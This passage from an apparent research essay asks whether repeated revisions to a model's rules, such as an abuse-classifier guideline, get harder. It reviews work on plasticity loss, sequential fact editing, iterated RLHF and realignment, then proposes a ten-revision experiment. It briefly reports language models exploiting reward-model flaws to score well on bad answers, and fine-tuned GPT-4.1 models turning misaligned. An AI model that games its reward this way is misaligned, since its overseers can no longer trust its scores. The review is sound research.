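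T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, T is 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For one with 7 billion it is about 9 trillion tokens, though that figure extends the formula to a model 22 times larger than any they tested.

On this evidence, a few revisions would matter very little. If each revision took 100 million tokens of training, ten would take a billion, which is a fifth of one block. Plasticity also declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed the languages evenly throughout training, so the amount of training may matter even when the task never changes. A large model could therefore lose plasticity during pretraining, before its developers revise their understanding of the task.

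Fine-tuning may do more harm per token. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes models that became hard to improve with reinforcement learning after too much training on example answers. The researchers could restore the lost plasticity by moving all the weights partway back towards the original model or by resetting selected neurons. A developer who trained heavily on the old rule might therefore find the next fix harder, but could undo some of the damage.

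### Many edits to one model

Research on editing facts comes closer to testing premise 4 directly, because it applies thousands of changes to the same model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, note that one would expect early edits to become a growing burden. They tested this by making the same later edits twice, once after all the earlier edits and once without them.

The later edits worked better when they followed the earlier ones. Both editing methods in this test used lifelong normalisation, which keeps a running average of the signals that determine each edit and uses it to scale the next. Every edit improves the average, so later edits are better calibrated. When the researchers removed the normalisation, performance collapsed. They proved that under certain conditions the early edits act like extra samples for the average, which suggests that a short warm-up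 with similar edits could provide the same benefit.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the outcome depends on the editing method. Two common methods, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one edit after another, had failed after 2,000 edits, damaging both the edits and the model's general language ability. When the researchers made 10,000 edits jointly, the edits lasted and the model kept working.

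They traced the difference to how far the weights can move from their original values. The largest possible movement grows in proportion to the number of edits when a method ignores earlier edits, but only logarithmically when it takes some account of them, so that each edit adds less than the one before. Liu and colleagues derived an update that keeps a running summary of all previous edits. After each edit, the weights are the same, apart from rounding errors, as if all the edits so far had been made at once.

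Other methods still fail after relatively few edits. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that accuracy had dropped sharply by 50 edits. With methods that changed the weights directly, the most recent quarter of the edits scored considerably higher than the earliest quarter, because the early edits had worked but later ones erased them.

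All these edits concern single facts. Changing who leads a country replaces one answer, whereas redefining abuse affects how thousands of borderline cases are classified. The editing results show that a long history of changes doesn't have to make the next one harder, but they don't show how often it does for concepts.

Repeated training from human feedback is a closer match in method. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds in which developers collect new preferences, train a new reward model to score answers, and then train the language model on those scores. A language model can exploit flaws in the reward model to earn high scores for bad answers. This problem shrank with each round, though the improvements began to level off after three. However, the intended standard stayed the same throughout, which made improvement in later rounds easier than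 if the standard had changed.

### What a new model clears

Developers can train a new base model instead of updating the same one indefinitely. This discards the old weights, along with any hidden traces of old rules and any loss of plasticity from earlier fixes. In the repeated-feedback simulations, restarting each round from the original model was most robust, although it left less room for optimisation.

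More capable models may also need fewer examples to learn a revised rule. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports experiments in which three sizes of GPT-4.1 became misaligned after fine-tuning on trivia or code and were then realigned. The full model recovered more than the mini and nano versions. The nano model trained on code was more harmful after realignment than before.

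This seems to conflict with the finding that rebound is stronger in larger models. Both results would make sense if larger models learn more from each example, whether it teaches the new rule or the old one. Fixes would then take fewer examples as models improve, but they would also be less durable. Neither study tested this explanation.

Newer models also comply better with current rules. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than GPT-4o. If fixes were becoming much harder, we might expect compliance to stall. But OpenAI may have put far more effort into training the later model to follow the Spec, and compliance scores don't measure that effort.

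Training a new model removes less of the lag if the training data include older models' outputs. Suppose an old abuse classifier labeled more than half of the mocking threads in the data "acceptable", and nothing but the label distinguished them from the other mocking threads. A new classifier trained on those labels would let mocking threads through, even if it started from random weights.

For language models, the proportions are harder to determine. Huang and colleagues excluded Qwen3-8B-Base from their safety tests because the released "base" model already showed safety alignment. They don't say how it got there, and the model's developers may have intended it, but base models clearly don't always start out blank. A new base model also learns any older human conventions in its training text. Switching to one replaces the old weights, but it doesn't replace the data, the graders or the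 programs that read the model's scores.

### The weakest premise

Premise 4 is the weakest. None of these studies revised one concept repeatedly and measured whether each revision took more work than the last. When researchers made many changes to one model, later changes became harder with some methods and easier with others. Some evidence suggests that fixes become less durable and have more side effects, but most of it comes from small models or edited facts, and several remedies work. The evidence that the network itself becomes harder to change is even weaker, because researchers have seen language models lose plasticity only after far more training than a revision needs.

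The argument that fixes get harder over time is stronger for the software around the network than for the network itself. The longer a classifier runs, the more patches engineers can add to it and the more programs can come to depend on its scores, as Sculley and colleagues warned from experience at Google. This would make the tenth revision more work than the first even if the network learned it just as easily, though nobody appears to have measured that either.

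### Measuring the first, fifth and tenth revision

An experiment could start with an open language model trained to apply the abuse guideline, then train it on ten revisions to that guideline, each changing about the same number of verdicts. Some revisions are harder to learn than others, so researchers would need to vary the order. They could use ten orders, chosen so that each revision appears once in each position, and then compare how hard the mockery rule is to learn when it comes first, fifth and tenth.

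At each position they would record how many new labels the model needs to reach 90% accuracy on the revised messages. They would also record side effects, measured as the share of other verdicts that go from right to wrong, and durability, measured as the share of corrected verdicts that are still correct after a fixed amount of unrelated training, such as answering cookery questions.

The researchers would need several versions of the experiment to find the cause of any change.

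| Version | What the researchers do | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Train the model left by the previous revision | The total effect of earlier revisions |
| Matched | Give the same amount of earlier training, all under the original guideline | The effect of training alone |
| Restarted | Return to the original pretrained model and use only current labels | How much a fresh start clears |
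| Recycled | Restart, but let the previous model label some of the data | How much returns through the data |
| Written | Leave the weights alone and edit the policy text | The cost of a growing policy |

Suppose that in the continued version, the mockery rule needs 1,000 labels when it is taught first and 1,600 when it is taught tenth. If it also needs 1,600 in the matched version, the increase comes from the amount of training, not the earlier revisions. If it needs only 1,000 there, the earlier revisions made the rule harder to teach. The label count might also fall. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues call this forward transfer, where earlier tasks help with later ones.

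The written version needs a separate measure of overhead, because the model reads the whole policy every time it judges a thread. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured this overhead for written instructions to coding agents. A revision's overhead came almost entirely from the longer text, and adding the rule made compliance worse in 5% of the combinations of rule and model. If each of ten revisions adds 100 tokens to the abuse policy, the model must read 1,000 more tokens for every later verdict.

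At least one of the ten revisions should restore a rule that an earlier one removed. Rehearsal priming predicts that the model will learn this revision unusually quickly, so the researchers should analyse it separately to avoid hiding a rise in the number of labels the others need. They should also repeat the series with models of several sizes, since a larger model may need fewer labels for each revision but forget more of the revisions afterwards.

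A laboratory can't reproduce ten years of patches, or all the systems that have come to use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. To study their effects, a company could log the hours its staff spend on labelling, testing and repairing other systems for each real revision, along with the number of verdicts the revision changed. Dividing the hours by the number of changed verdicts would give a rough measure of effort to compare across revisions.
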